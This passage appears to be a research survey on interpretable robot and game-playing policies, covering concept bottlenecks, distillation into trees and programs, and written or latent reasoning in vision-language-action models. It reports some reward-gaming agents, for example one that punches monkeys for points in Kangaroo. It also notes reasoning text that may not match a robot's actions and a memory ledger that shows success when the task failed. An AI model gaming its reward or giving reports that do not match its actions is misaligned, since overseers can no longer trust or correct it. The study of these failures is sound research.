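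With labels from GPT-4o, a vision-language model released in 2024, policies reached 83% and 88% of the maximum in the grid worlds but less than 25% in the other three environments. GPT-4o got 82% of the concept values wrong in Boxing and 87% in Pong, where it had to report positions in pixels. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to automatic labelling today. In the grid worlds, the policy's concept errors almost exactly matched GPT-4o's, so a policy of this kind is likely to repeat its labeller's mistakes even when the labeller is a newer model.

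*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) compares readable policies with unconstrained ones. Its readable agents, called SCoBots, start from a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed functions turn this list into relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learns to play from the relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree. At one point in the game Skiing, for example, the tree steers right because the skier is more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left flag.

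On five of nine Atari games, the trees scored better than standard image-processing networks trained on the same number of frames, and on the other four they scored about as well. Delfosse and colleagues helped the trees considerably by removing concepts they judged unimportant, adding rewards in some games, and reading the objects' positions from the game's memory instead of the picture. In Skiing, the added rewards seem to explain the result, since the trees reached human scores with them, while SCoBots without guidance and the pixel networks both did worse than random play. The comparison therefore shows that readable concepts and expert guidance together can match an unguided network, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts.

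Without the relations, the tree agents did worse on six games, while the neural versions did noticeably worse on only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, but a tree that tests one coordinate at a time needs many branches to approximate it. The choice of concepts therefore affects performance most when the rest of the policy is simple.

### Turning a network into a tree or program

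Trees are hard to train directly by trial and error, because a test such as "is the distance above 15?" gives no gradient. So researchers often train a neural network first and then fit a simpler model to its behaviour, a method called *distillation*. In the simplest version, the network plays, a program records the states and actions, and the simpler model learns to predict the actions from the states. Like other forms of imitation, this suffers from compounding error.

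An algorithm called DAgger corrects this by letting the simpler model play. The network labels each state that comes up with the action it would have taken, and the model trains again on everything collected so far. A variant, Q-DAgger, also gives each state a weight:

$$w(s)=V^*(s)-\min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

$V^*$ and $Q^*$ mean the same as in the bound for merged states, but here they are the network's own estimates. The weight is therefore the largest loss in value that one bad action could cause. It is close to zero where every action is fine, so the tree uses its limited number of branches on decisions that matter.

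In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled existing networks into about 40,000 policies for 16 environments. These policies were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees whose tests combine several variables, and very small neural networks. To compare their readability without recruiting readers, the researchers rewrote each policy as plain Python code that does one operation after another. They used the code's running time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and its size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. The code for a large tree can be long but run quickly, because each decision follows only one path through the tree.

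Before the rewriting, policies of the same type but very different sizes had almost the same running time, which would contradict user studies in which people found larger trees harder to understand. The running times of the rewritten versions agreed better with those studies. They are still only stand-ins for human understanding, and nobody in this experiment had to read a policy and predict what it would do.

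The distilled policies almost always matched the original networks on eight simple control tasks, but on average they did worse on four simulated robots and four Atari games. Kohler and colleagues then took the best policy of each type for each task and ran it for another 100 episodes. The table covers the four tasks they discuss in most detail.

| Task | State variables | What the distilled policies achieved |
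|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | More readable policies lost no reward, up to a point. A small neural network offered the best balance. |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | Some fairly readable policies reached the target score. |
| Pong | 20 | Only policies above a certain level of readability won. A tree offered the best balance. |
| Seaquest | 180 | No policy reached the target score. |

Readability need not lower the return, and no type of policy was best across tasks. In Pong, readability even seemed to help. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity acts as regularisation, which would lower estimation error. Smaller neural networks were also easier to verify, a benefit that the return doesn't measure. A program could prove much faster that no state within a given range would lead to a given action, such as a lander firing towards the ground when it is already low.

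The number of state variables predicted more of the variation in readability than any other feature of the environment. This fits the Seaquest result, but with only four Atari games, something else about Seaquest may also explain the difficulty. SCoBots outscored a pixel network in that game, which doesn't contradict the result from Kohler and colleagues because they required a fixed score of 2,000.

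### Linear formulas for continuous control

Their target scores for the simulated robots were modest. They counted HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, as solved at 3,000 points, whereas a full-size neural network in another study averaged 11,810. That study is by Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, in *SMOSE*, who trained readable policies directly by reinforcement learning instead of distilling them. A SMOSE policy consists of eight linear formulas, or experts, and a linear router. At each step the router computes a score for every expert and hands control to the one with the highest:

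$$a=\theta_m s,\qquad m=\arg\max_j\,(\Theta s)_j$$

Here $s$ is the list of state variables, $\theta_m$ is the weights of expert $m$, and $\Theta$ is the weights of the router. An extra penalty during training discourages the router from relying on only a few experts. The table shows average scores on six simulated bodies. Vincze and colleagues took three types of earlier readable policy from other studies, reading their scores off published graphs, and the table shows the best of the three.

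| Task | SMOSE | Best earlier readable policy | Neural network with about as many weights | Full-size neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,224 | 1,090 | 4,021 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 2,005 | 3,224 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 2,211 | 4,894 | 5,255 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 6,389 | 8,992 | 11,810 |
| Reacher | −5.5 | −58.5 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 280 | 72 | 69 |

SMOSE comes close to the full-size network on Walker2d and Hopper, but reaches only 62% of its score on Ant and HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, the full-size network outscores SMOSE by 4,500 points, while the network with about as many weights as SMOSE outscores it by only 1,682, so most of the gap comes from having fewer weights. On Ant, the smaller network accounts for 1,649 of the 2,010-point gap, so the linear form, or the difficulty of training it, matters more. Three of the ten Ant policies did badly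 late in training and pulled the average down, which suggests that better training would close part of the gap on Ant.

On Swimmer, readable programs produced by evolutionary search scored best, and every neural network trained with the same algorithm as SMOSE did poorly. A comparison between one readable policy and one neural network can therefore reflect the training method as much as readability. Ant, the largest of these bodies, has eight motors and 27 state variables, which is a lot for a formula someone has to read but little compared with what a camera provides.

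### Small circuits for driving

Another approach keeps the neural network but makes it small enough to examine neuron by neuron. *Neural circuit policies* have sparse wiring inspired by a worm's nervous system, with a layer of command neurons just before the output. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared these policies with five other types of similarly sized network on a pendulum, a simulated runner and a lane-following car.

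Neurons are easier to interpret if each responds to a single, different behaviour, a property known as *disentanglement*. Measuring this requires a list of behaviours, which nobody has for a learned policy. For each neuron, Wang and colleagues therefore fitted a decision tree that predicts its output from variables a person understands, such as the car's heading and distance from the lane centre. Each path through a tree, for example "close to the centre and pointing left", counts as one behaviour.

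They then calculated three measures. One is how much a neuron's output varies within a behaviour, and another is how exclusively each neuron relates to a single behaviour. The third, the mutual information gap, is how much more the most informative neuron reveals about a behaviour than the runner-up does. Leaving out a correction for overlapping behaviours, it is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I[z^{i^*};P_k]-\max_{j\neq i^*}I[z^{j};P_k]}{H[P_k]}$$

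where $P_k$ is one of the $K$ behaviours, $z^j$ is the output of neuron $j$, $i^*$ is the most informative neuron, $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. A behaviour that a single neuron tracks perfectly and no other neuron tracks at all contributes 1, and one that two neurons track equally well contributes 0.

The neural circuit policy had the largest gap on all three tasks. On the car task, its gap was 0.39, compared with 0.20 for the next best network. One of its neurons responded differently depending on the car's position in the lane, with finer distinctions on the right-hand side. On the runner task, one neuron followed the rhythm of the gait, and another was most active when the runner was about to trip, so its activity could serve as a warning signal.

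It is less certain that a larger gap makes a network easier for people to understand. Wang and colleagues judged this by the size of the trees, because an earlier user study had found that people take longer over larger explanations. On the driving task, the gap had a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.77 with their measures of tree size and complexity. But with only six networks, a correlation of 0.77 would arise by chance about one time in ten. Their comparison also ranks the networks only by readability, so it doesn't show whether the more readable ones drive worse.

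### Instructions from laypeople

Researchers chose the concepts and structures in all of these systems. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) investigated whether people without technical training could do so. In the study, 34 people, 29 of them with little or no experience of developing AI, taught a simulated racing car to drive. One group only gave demonstrations with a gamepad, which were used to train an ordinary neural network. The other group could also give instructions such as "slow down before turns". A language model turned the instructions into a short program in which named quantities feed into one another, and the demonstrations set the program's weights.

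For example, when instructed to stay in the middle of the road, the language model might compute steering as a weighted sum of three quantities: the average sideways offset of the track ahead, its average direction and the car's current heading. Participants could watch the car drive, read an English summary of its strategy, and add or withdraw instructions until they were satisfied.

The policies in the group that gave instructions were significantly more robust, and the system was no harder to use. Lower estimation error is a plausible reason, because beginners give few, imperfect demonstrations and a sparse program is less able to copy irrelevant details from them. However, the language model also added driving knowledge that the instructions lacked and set the initial weights, which was help the other group didn't have. A third group, with programs written by the language model without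 any instructions, would have shown how much the participants contributed.

The English summary also omits how strongly each quantity affects the steering after training. The language model writes the summary while designing the program, before the demonstrations adjust the weights, so it describes only which quantities have an effect. A weight could even change sign while the summary stayed the same.

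### From simulator variables to camera images

Most of these policies received a short list of meaningful numbers. The racing car's program used the coordinates of the track, although its teachers were given images, and SMOSE used the positions and speeds of joints. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and the brightness of one pixel has no stable meaning that a tree could test, so another system has to turn the image into concepts first.

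iTRACE, a method from *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), automates much of this. A vision-language model proposes useful features from sample frames, such as the position of the next ski gate. A second model writes code that computes these features after a segmentation program has divided the frame into objects. That code is about 20,000 times too slow for reinforcement learning, so a small image network learns to reproduce its output from 7,000 frames. A tree then learns to choose actions from the features. In Atari Skiing, a grid world and a simple highway simulator, the trees scored close to networks that worked directly from pixels.

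These scenes are much easier to divide into objects than a real kitchen, and even so a decoration in Skiing was sometimes labelled as the skier. Real cameras also bring shadows, reflections and objects that hide one another. When Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects at random and blurred the positions by about three pixels, the neural versions of their SCoBots agents got noticeably worse only in Kangaroo. This is somewhat reassuring, but independent random errors are a mild test, since errors from a real camera can affect the same object for seconds at a time.

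The results should carry over best to tasks in which a few known quantities determine the right action, such as lane keeping, where steering depends mostly on offset and heading. Wang and colleagues trained their driving networks on camera images in a simulator that draws on real driving data, but the small circuit took its input from an image network that nobody can read. For a robot clearing a table, the list of concepts would have to cover the shape, pose and slipperiness of objects that the designer has never seen. No experiment described here attempted that, and all of them took place in games or simulators. The experiments give good evidence that the step from concepts to action can be readable with little loss of performance, but only weak evidence about the step from camera images to concepts.

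### Reading a goal from a control rule

A person may be able to work through a rule by hand and still not know what it is for. Kohler and colleagues print a complete linear policy for MountainCar, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. Writing $p$ for the car's position and $v$ for its velocity to the right, the policy calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

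$$\begin{aligned}\text{push left:}&\quad 0.969p-30.830v+0.575\\ \text{coast:}&\quad -0.205p+22.592v-0.63\\ \text{push right:}&\quad -0.763p+8.237v+0.054\end{aligned}$$

Near the bottom of the valley, at $p=-0.5$, a car moving right at 0.03 gets scores of −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so it pushes right. If it is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so it pushes left. The car mostly pushes in the direction it is already moving, which builds up its swing. Its goal is a flag on the right-hand hill, but the flag doesn't appear in the formulas. A reader who didn't know the task might conclude that the car was meant to swing forever.

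SMOSE policies have the same problem. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target, but Vincze and colleagues interpret one of the eight experts as pushing the fingertip away. They suggest that another expert also pushes it away, to build momentum that the others then use. The purpose of each expert's formula depends on when the router selects it and what happens next.

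Named objects make a wrong goal easier to spot. When Delfosse and colleagues trained a SCoBot on Pong without guidance, its tree compared the height of its own paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height has a correlation above 99% with the ball's. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent played no better than chance. Ordinary networks trained on pixels also played no better than chance, even though maps of the image regions that mattered to them had highlighted the ball. After the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of concepts and retrained the agent, it could play both versions.

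The researchers still needed to know the aim of Pong to recognise the rule as a mistake. In Kangaroo, where a mother is supposed to climb to her captive joey, the unguided agent stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys because that earned more points. Its tree correctly describes when to punch. The error was in the reward, and agents completed the level after Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey.

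Grupen inferred agents' goals in a game of capture the flag by overwriting one concept at a time in their concept bottlenecks and measuring how much reward the team lost. For one agent, the team lost reward only when the overwritten concept described the agent itself, its own flag or the opposing attacker, which suggested that it was defending. Its teammate depended on concepts for both flags and every other player, as an attacker would. Recordings of the game confirmed both roles. Both bottlenecks had units only for where things were and what state they were in, and none for attacking or defending.

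## Subgoals written in words

Unlike a concept bottleneck, ordinary language needs no fixed list of concepts, and vision-language-action models (VLAs) have already learned much of it from web data. *Embodied chain of thought* makes use of this by having a VLA write about the scene, its plan and its next subtask before it acts. The idea comes from language models, which answer many hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps.

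### How embodied chain of thought works

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the technique. They built on OpenVLA, the strongest openly available VLA at the time. Its language model was too small to reason well when simply told to think step by step, so they trained it on demonstrations that came with reasoning text. They used Bridge V2, a dataset of 60,000 demonstrations on a tabletop arm with more than 2.5 million individual steps. Labelling these by hand was impractical, so a series of pretrained models did it in seven days:

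1. A vision-language model described the scene.
2. An object detector found the objects in the description and drew a box around each.
3. A program checked where the arm moved over the next four steps and chose one of 729 stock phrases, such as "move left".
4. Two image models located the gripper in the picture.
5. Gemini 1.0, a large language model, received the instruction, the description and the movements. It wrote a plan, named the current subtask at each step and briefly explained both the subtask and the movement.

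These labels describe each demonstration in hindsight. "Move left" describes what the arm did next, and the plan is a guess, generated by Gemini, at what the human operator intended, since nobody asked the operators.

The trained policy writes in a fixed order, from general to specific. It restates the task, lists a plan, names the current subtask and the next movement, and then gives the pixel positions of the gripper and of every object. The action follows as seven more *tokens*, the units in which a language model reads and writes. Each of the seven selects one of 256 bins for one dimension of the movement. Writing $r$ for the reasoning text and $a$ for the action, the policy is

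$$\pi_\theta(a,r\mid o,\ell)=\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell,r)\;\pi_\theta(r\mid o,\ell)$$

This action factor includes the instruction $\ell$ as well as the observation $o$, unlike the one in π0.5. Both can therefore affect the action without passing through the text, so the model could write one plan and carry out another. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge this but found that the text usually matched what the arm did.

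They tested each policy 314 times on a real arm, and many of the tasks involved unfamiliar objects or instructions. From a familiar camera position, the reasoning policy succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 44% for OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations. From a new camera position, the figures were 64% and 30%. A third version, which wrote only about subtasks, scored 48% from both positions. From the familiar position, subtasks therefore account for only 4 of the 22 points gained, and the rest came from text about movements and positions. OpenVLA did better at putting a mushroom in a tall cup, succeeding in 80% of attempts from the familiar position, compared with 30% for the reasoning policy.

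People can also intervene by changing the text a policy generates before it acts. In one failure, the policy had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver it was supposed to pick up, and the arm reached for the hammer. On the hardest tasks, where the policy succeeded only 32% of the time, Zawalski and colleagues let a person interrupt once per attempt with a comment such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to reflect the comment, and the policy acted on the new text for five steps. Success rose by 48 percentage points. Policies without reasoning text received the correction as part of their instruction and improved less.

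### The delay

The reasoning increases the output from 7 tokens per step to about 350, which a language model has to produce one at a time. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a consumer graphics card, a policy that writes before acting makes 0.3 to 0.5 decisions a second, while the same architecture without the text makes 3 to 4. Optimised software on a data-centre chip raised the reasoning policy's rate to between 1 and 1.2. At 0.3 to 0.5 decisions a second, the object that slid past the gripper at 50 mm per second would travel 100 to 170 mm before the robot responded.

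The policy can run faster if it writes less often. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, reads text much faster than it writes it, so the policy can keep its plan for several steps and update only the details. Zawalski and colleagues found that holding the high-level text for five steps increased speed by 24%. Running two copies of the policy, one to update the plan and one to act on the latest version, increased speed by 40% but needed twice the computing power. Neither method appeared to lower success, although 25 trials per method may be too few to detect a moderate loss. The policy was still slow, and text from several steps ago may describe a scene that has since changed.

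### Testing why the text helps

The benefit may come from learning to write the text, in which case a robot could skip the writing after training. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation against two others. The text may act as a curriculum, letting the network learn the easy step from "move left" to a motor command before the hard step from pixels to a command. Or it may only give the network more computation, since every extra token passes through all its layers.

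They trained variants that each kept only part of the original recipe:

- *Pre-training* teaches the model to write the reasoning first, then trains it on actions alone.
- *Co-training* teaches both at once in separate examples, half of them with text and half with actions.
- *Reasoning dropout* puts the text before the action, as in the full method, but leaves it out of some examples so that the policy can also act without it.
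- *Scaffolding* shows the model the text during training, again with some examples left bare, but never trains it to write any.
- *Thinking tokens* replace the text with 100 to 300 meaningless tokens.

Only the last of these generates anything before acting. The simulated tests used LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks, in its standard version and two harder ones with shifted or additional objects. Each policy made 13,500 attempts. The researchers then tried the most promising variants on a real robot arm with the Bridge data, making 111 attempts per policy. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

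| Training | Text before acting? | LIBERO-90 | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| Full embodied chain of thought | Yes | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning pre-training | No | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Scaffolding | No | 70.3 | – |
| Co-training | No | 69.3 | – |
| Thinking tokens | Meaningless tokens | 63.4 to 63.9 | – |

In simulation, meaningless tokens lowered success by about 4 points, so the explanation based on computation failed, at least for the fairly small, billion-parameter model tested. Scaffolding gave a gain of 2.9 points, which weakly supports the curriculum idea. Dropout differs from scaffolding only in that the model also practises writing the text, and it gave a gain of 9 points. Learning to write therefore had a larger effect, provided that the action could use what the model had learned. Chen and colleagues suspect that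 co-training did poorly because the network learned its two jobs in largely separate parts, so the reasoning never improved the actions.

On LIBERO-90, a policy trained with dropout could stop writing its reasoning with no measurable loss in performance. But on the real arm, full reasoning beat dropout by 17 points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. Its 8-point lead over pre-training could be due to chance. Without the text, the dropout policy tended to pick up the wrong object or collide with something. When the target was a raised plate or pot, full reasoning succeeded in 58% of attempts and dropout in 25%. When the policy had to reach for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, the rates were 67% and 22%, and pre-training never succeeded. When the robot had to move an object to the left or right of another, however, both policies without text succeeded every time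 and full reasoning only 75% of the time. The Bridge instructions contain many examples of "left" and "right", so the policies may have learned these words well enough to need no intermediate step.

Chen and colleagues suggest that LIBERO-90 is narrow enough for a network to absorb the reasoning completely, because the plan and the objects hardly vary within a task. They recommend full reasoning where performance matters more than speed.

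### Hiding the text from the action

A policy trained with dropout learns to act both with and without text, and practises each on only part of the data. Lu and colleagues avoided this in their TacitVLA study by training three separate policies, each with a vision-language backbone that feeds an action expert. *No Reasoning* is never given reasoning text. *Explicit Reasoning* learns to write the text, and its action expert reads it. *TacitVLA* learns to write the same text, but its action expert never reads what the backbone writes for the current step.

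The last two differ by a single entry in the *attention mask*, a table that determines which parts of a sequence each part may draw on. During training, the sequence contains the context $c$ (the images, the instruction and the robot's state), the reasoning text $r$, a tokenised copy $\tilde a$ of the correct action, and the positions where the action expert works out the action $a$. In both policies these positions may draw on $c$ and never on $\tilde a$, which would give away the answer. They may draw on $r$ only in Explicit Reasoning. The training loss is the same for both:

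$$L=L_{\text{flow}}(a)+\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}(r,\tilde a)$$

The action expert generates a movement by adjusting random numbers in small steps, and $L_{\text{flow}}$ penalises adjustments in the wrong direction. $L_{\text{CE}}$, the usual language-model loss, penalises the backbone for giving a low probability to the correct next token. λ sets the weight of $L_{\text{CE}}$.

TacitVLA's gain over No Reasoning measures the benefit of learning to write the text, and Explicit Reasoning's gain over TacitVLA measures the additional benefit of reading it. The second benefit is likely to be small. The backbone writes $r$ from $c$ alone, and the action expert already has $c$, so the text adds computation but no information. Reading the text could still help if the action expert would fail to work out its content from $c$ alone.

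The table shows the results on tasks where the policy discards the text after each action.

| | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus success (%) | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| LIBERO latency (ms) | 147 | 495 | 147 |
| Driving: scene score (%) | 46.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| Driving: displacement error (m) | 1.17 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Driving: km per infraction | 0.87 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
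| Driving latency (ms) | 127 | 269 | 127 |

Learning to write the text raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 5.3 points, and reading it added only 0.6. In the driving tests, where the text was a sentence such as "Slow down for the red straight traffic light ahead", the change in scene score from reading it was well within the noise. Reading may have reduced infractions (at-fault collisions and departures from the road). Explicit Reasoning caused a collision in 5.5% of runs and left the road in 9.0%, compared with 6.7% and 10.0% for TacitVLA. It drove 1.01 km per infraction, compared with 0.87 km for TacitVLA, which went no further than the policy trained without any text. When collisions that were not the car's fault are included, however, TacitVLA had slightly fewer.

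The near-tie on LIBERO-Plus also includes two large differences that almost cancel out, at about 145 cases each. When the camera moved, Explicit Reasoning succeeded in 51.5% of cases, TacitVLA in 42.2% and No Reasoning in 41.0%. When the images were noisy, TacitVLA succeeded in 60.0% and Explicit Reasoning in 51.1%, slightly below No Reasoning. Writing out where things are may help the arm adjust to a new viewpoint, while noisy images may produce wrong text that misleads it. But Lu and colleagues trained each policy only once, and two training runs of the same design can differ in which disturbances they handle well, so the gaps may have nothing to do with the text.

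### Text as memory

Some tasks require the robot to remember what the camera no longer shows. In Press Button, from the simulated benchmark RMBench, two numbers lie on the table. The left number tells the arm how many times to press the left button, and the other number gives the count for the middle button. The arm then presses a third button to confirm. The scene looks much the same after two presses as after three. Lu and colleagues gave their reasoning policies a *ledger*, a running list of the subtasks each policy has written so far, which becomes part of the context for every later action.

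TacitVLA's action expert can read the ledger, and is barred only from the entry for the current step. The backbone can therefore write that entry while the arm is already moving. If computing the action takes $T_{\text{action}}$, writing the entry takes $T_{\text{reason}}$ and carrying out the movement takes $T_{\text{exec}}$, the latency is

$$T_{\text{action}}+\max(0,\;T_{\text{reason}}-T_{\text{exec}})$$

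compared with $T_{\text{action}}+T_{\text{reason}}$ for Explicit Reasoning. On the counting tasks of RoboMME, another memory benchmark, the three times are 127, 93 and 800 ms. The writing fits easily into the movement, and TacitVLA responds in 127 ms instead of 220. Longer text would not always fit. The scene descriptions on LIBERO take about 345 ms to write and each movement lasts only 250 ms, so if the policy had to keep them as memory, its latency would rise from 147 to about 242 ms.

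On Press Button, No Reasoning succeeded in 7.7% of attempts, Explicit Reasoning in 73.3% and TacitVLA in 74.3%. No Reasoning lacked both the ledger and the training on text, so this comparison cannot separate their effects, but only the ledger holds the count. On three other RMBench tasks, all three policies scored within a point of one another. Text that serves as memory can therefore determine whether a policy succeeds, but only on tasks that need such a record.

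The results on RoboMME were less favourable. When the researchers trained policies on its four counting tasks alone, No Reasoning scored 79.0%, Explicit Reasoning 86.7% and TacitVLA 89.5%. When they trained on all 16 tasks, with text for only the counting tasks, the overall scores were 46.5%, 45.8% and 48.1%. Explicit Reasoning still gained about 2 points on counting, but on one group of four tasks without text it scored 27.7%, against 35.2% for No Reasoning. No policy writes anything during those tasks, so neither misleading text nor delay can explain the loss. If the loss is more than chance, it must have arisen in training. Learning to read text on some tasks may have left the action expert less prepared for tasks without it.

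The weight of the text in the training loss, λ, also mattered. At the smallest of the three values tested on the counting tasks, Explicit Reasoning scored 73.0%, just below No Reasoning, while TacitVLA scored 82.5%. Someone who tested only that setting would have concluded that written reasoning helps only when the action is not conditioned on it.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Latent reasoning keeps an intermediate step before the action but represents it in vectors instead of words. It is faster because one vector can replace a sentence that would take dozens of tokens to write.

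In *Latent Reasoning VLA*, Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason in words, then gradually remove the words. The model, LaRA-VLA, first learns to write a chain of thought about the subtask, the target object and the movement, and to predict an encoding of what the camera will see next. In the second stage, vectors replace more and more of the words until no text remains. Nothing directly specifies what these vectors should contain, but the model must still use them to predict the next view and the correct action, so they have to contain useful information. In the final stage, an action expert learns to turn the vectors into smooth movements.

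Bai and colleagues compared several versions on SimplerEnv, a simulator for policies trained on real-robot data. The version without reasoning succeeded in 55.2% of attempts, the one with written reasoning in 58.3%, and the one with vectors in place of the text in 64.6%. Adding the predicted view raised this to 68.8%. Each version had 96 attempts, so vectors beat text by only six successes, and even the complete system's lead over text could be due to chance. The difference in latency is much clearer, at 135 ms for LaRA-VLA and 4,434 ms for the original embodied chain-of-thought policy on the same type of chip. LaRA-VLA is also a smaller model and uses a faster method to produce actions, so removing the text explains only part of that difference.

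Zhang and Shan (2026), in *MPCoT*, never use text in training at all. Their system encodes the images and the instruction as a vector $c$ and makes $M$ slightly different copies of it, each the start of a separate hypothesis about what to do. A small network $F$ then refines every copy $K$ times:

$$z_m^{(k)}=z_m^{(k-1)}+F\big(z_m^{(k-1)},\,c\big)$$

A scoring network gives each result a weight $p_m$, and the policy computes its action from the weighted average $\sum_m p_m z_m^{(K)}$. During training, the scorer learns to give higher weights to hypotheses that lead to movements like the demonstrator's and that a separate vision-language model predicts will make progress.

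MPCoT was tested on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot must complete five instructions in a row in an environment it has not seen. The ordinary policy completed all five in 72.9% of attempts, with a latency of 24 ms. With five refinements of four hypotheses, MPCoT reached 89.4% at 38 ms. A version that wrote text reached 88.4% at 135 ms.

The one-point gap between vectors and text is weak evidence about which is better, because the text policy had no training on reasoning. It was only prompted to describe the scene, name the remaining subgoal and think about the next action in a few words, about 20 tokens on average. MPCoT had extra components, an extra training signal and 50% more training time than the ordinary policy. The 15.5-point gain in success from the prompt alone is also surprising, since Zawalski and colleagues and Chen and colleagues consider prompting a poor way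 to get useful reasoning from a VLA. A policy trained on good reasoning text might have succeeded more often than MPCoT while still being slower.

Tests of MPCoT's variations suggest that most of its gain requires little deliberation. MPCoT scored 82.5% at 26 ms when it refined a single vector once, and 88.9% at 33 ms when it refined that vector five times. Using four hypotheses instead of one added half a point. On a real two-armed robot, MPCoT completed 123 of 150 attempts and the ordinary policy 107, but that test did not include a policy that writes text.

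The amount of latent reasoning can also vary from moment to moment. In AVA-VLA, presented in *Think Less, Act Early* (Lei and Shan, 2026), a policy updates a latent state step by step while a second network evaluates whether the state is good enough to act on. Reinforcement learning trains the updates, with a reward for completing the task and penalties for erratic changes. On LIBERO, stopping after an average of 2.3 steps instead of the full five cut latency from 312 to 145 ms and left success essentially unchanged, at 98.3% compared with 98.0% for five steps. Stopping after an average of 1.5 steps lowered success to 96.1%.

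Lei and Shan compare this with 892 ms for CoT-VLA, which they describe as explicit reasoning. Bai and colleagues classify CoT-VLA as a system that reasons in predicted images, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much written reasoning slows a policy. Lei and Shan's test with a matched latency budget is more relevant, and in it AVA-VLA outperformed the explicit-reasoning baselines. A policy that reasons in words can meet a tight budget only by writing less or by running a smaller or faster model. The result therefore favours vectors when the robot has a fixed deadline, but it does not show which kind of reasoning is better when there is time to finish.

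### Why the results on reading the text differ

Text can help a robot as a training target, as memory and as an input to the current action. The evidence for text as a training target is strong, because policies that learned to write text but acted without writing it beat policies without text in both the LIBERO-90 and the TacitVLA experiments. Memory is decisive on the few tasks that need it. Studies disagree on whether reading the text improves the current action. Chen and colleagues found that it helped substantially on a real arm, while Lu and colleagues found almost no benefit on four benchmarks.

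Part of the difference may come from how the policies were trained to act without text. Chen and colleagues' dropout policy had the text in many of its training examples but not at deployment, whereas TacitVLA's action expert worked without the current text from the start. This can't be the whole explanation, since the dropout policy did very well on LIBERO-90. The architectures also differ. Chen and colleagues' models produce actions as tokens, one after another, while TacitVLA's action expert reads the backbone's activity at every layer and so has more direct access to what the backbone has learned.

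Chen and colleagues' explanation was diversity, but the TacitVLA driving results count against a simple version of it. That policy learned from 3.8 million varied driving events, too many to memorise, yet reading its text did not improve its scene score. Whether the objects are unfamiliar may matter more. If a policy must write down the position of a mallet it has never handled, it has to identify the mallet on the table before it moves. A policy that goes straight to the action may reach for whatever it usually picks up. LIBERO-Plus changes the scenes but keeps the same 40 tasks, so it hardly tests this. A better test would be to train TacitVLA on the Bridge data and ask it for the wrench and the mallet.

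The quality of the text matters too. Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, criticise fixed templates like Zawalski and colleagues' because they make the policy process irrelevant details, such as every object in the scene. In their method, the model generates its own reasoning, and the reasoning that best predicts successful actions forms a new training set. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) also concludes that longer or denser text doesn't help by itself, and that unreliable labels for object locations can make a reasoning policy fail. Such errors carry over into actions generated from the text, as when the arm reached for the hammer. Policies that act without reading the text are less exposed, though bad labels can still harm their training.

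Stronger models may also gain less from written reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that it can make more capable embodied models worse, and recommends training on the text but generating it after the decision. If that holds generally, the large gain from 2024 is partly due to OpenVLA's weakness. The evidence now supports training on text but leaving it out of the action path for fast tasks with familiar objects. For slow tasks with unfamiliar objects, the Bridge results are still the best evidence, and they support keeping the text in the action path.

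### What a reader loses

People can still read TacitVLA's reasoning after the text is taken out of the action path, because the model can write it out while the arm moves. Lu and colleagues did this to produce examples for their paper, and it didn't change any of the actions. Writing the text uses computing power but causes no delay if it finishes in time. However, the text plays no part in choosing the movement.

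The most practical loss is the ability to correct the robot. When a person told Zawalski and colleagues' policy that the cup was tall, the arm could respond because the action depended on the revised text. Editing TacitVLA's current text on LIBERO would have no effect. A plan that appears only after the robot has acted also cannot be checked beforehand. No person could have read the text on LIBERO in time anyway, since the policy writes a full description in about a third of a second and acts at once. A program could read it in time and, for example, stop the arm if the text named the wrong object.

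On memory tasks, some of this control remains because past ledger entries feed into later actions, so changing an entry might change what the robot does next. But an entry records only which subtask the robot attempted, not whether it succeeded. On Press Button, TacitVLA's final ledger matched the instructions in 99.7% of episodes, but the robot completed the task in only 74.3%. In every failure, the ledger listed the right number of presses but the arm had made the wrong number, so someone reading the ledger would have thought the robot had succeeded.

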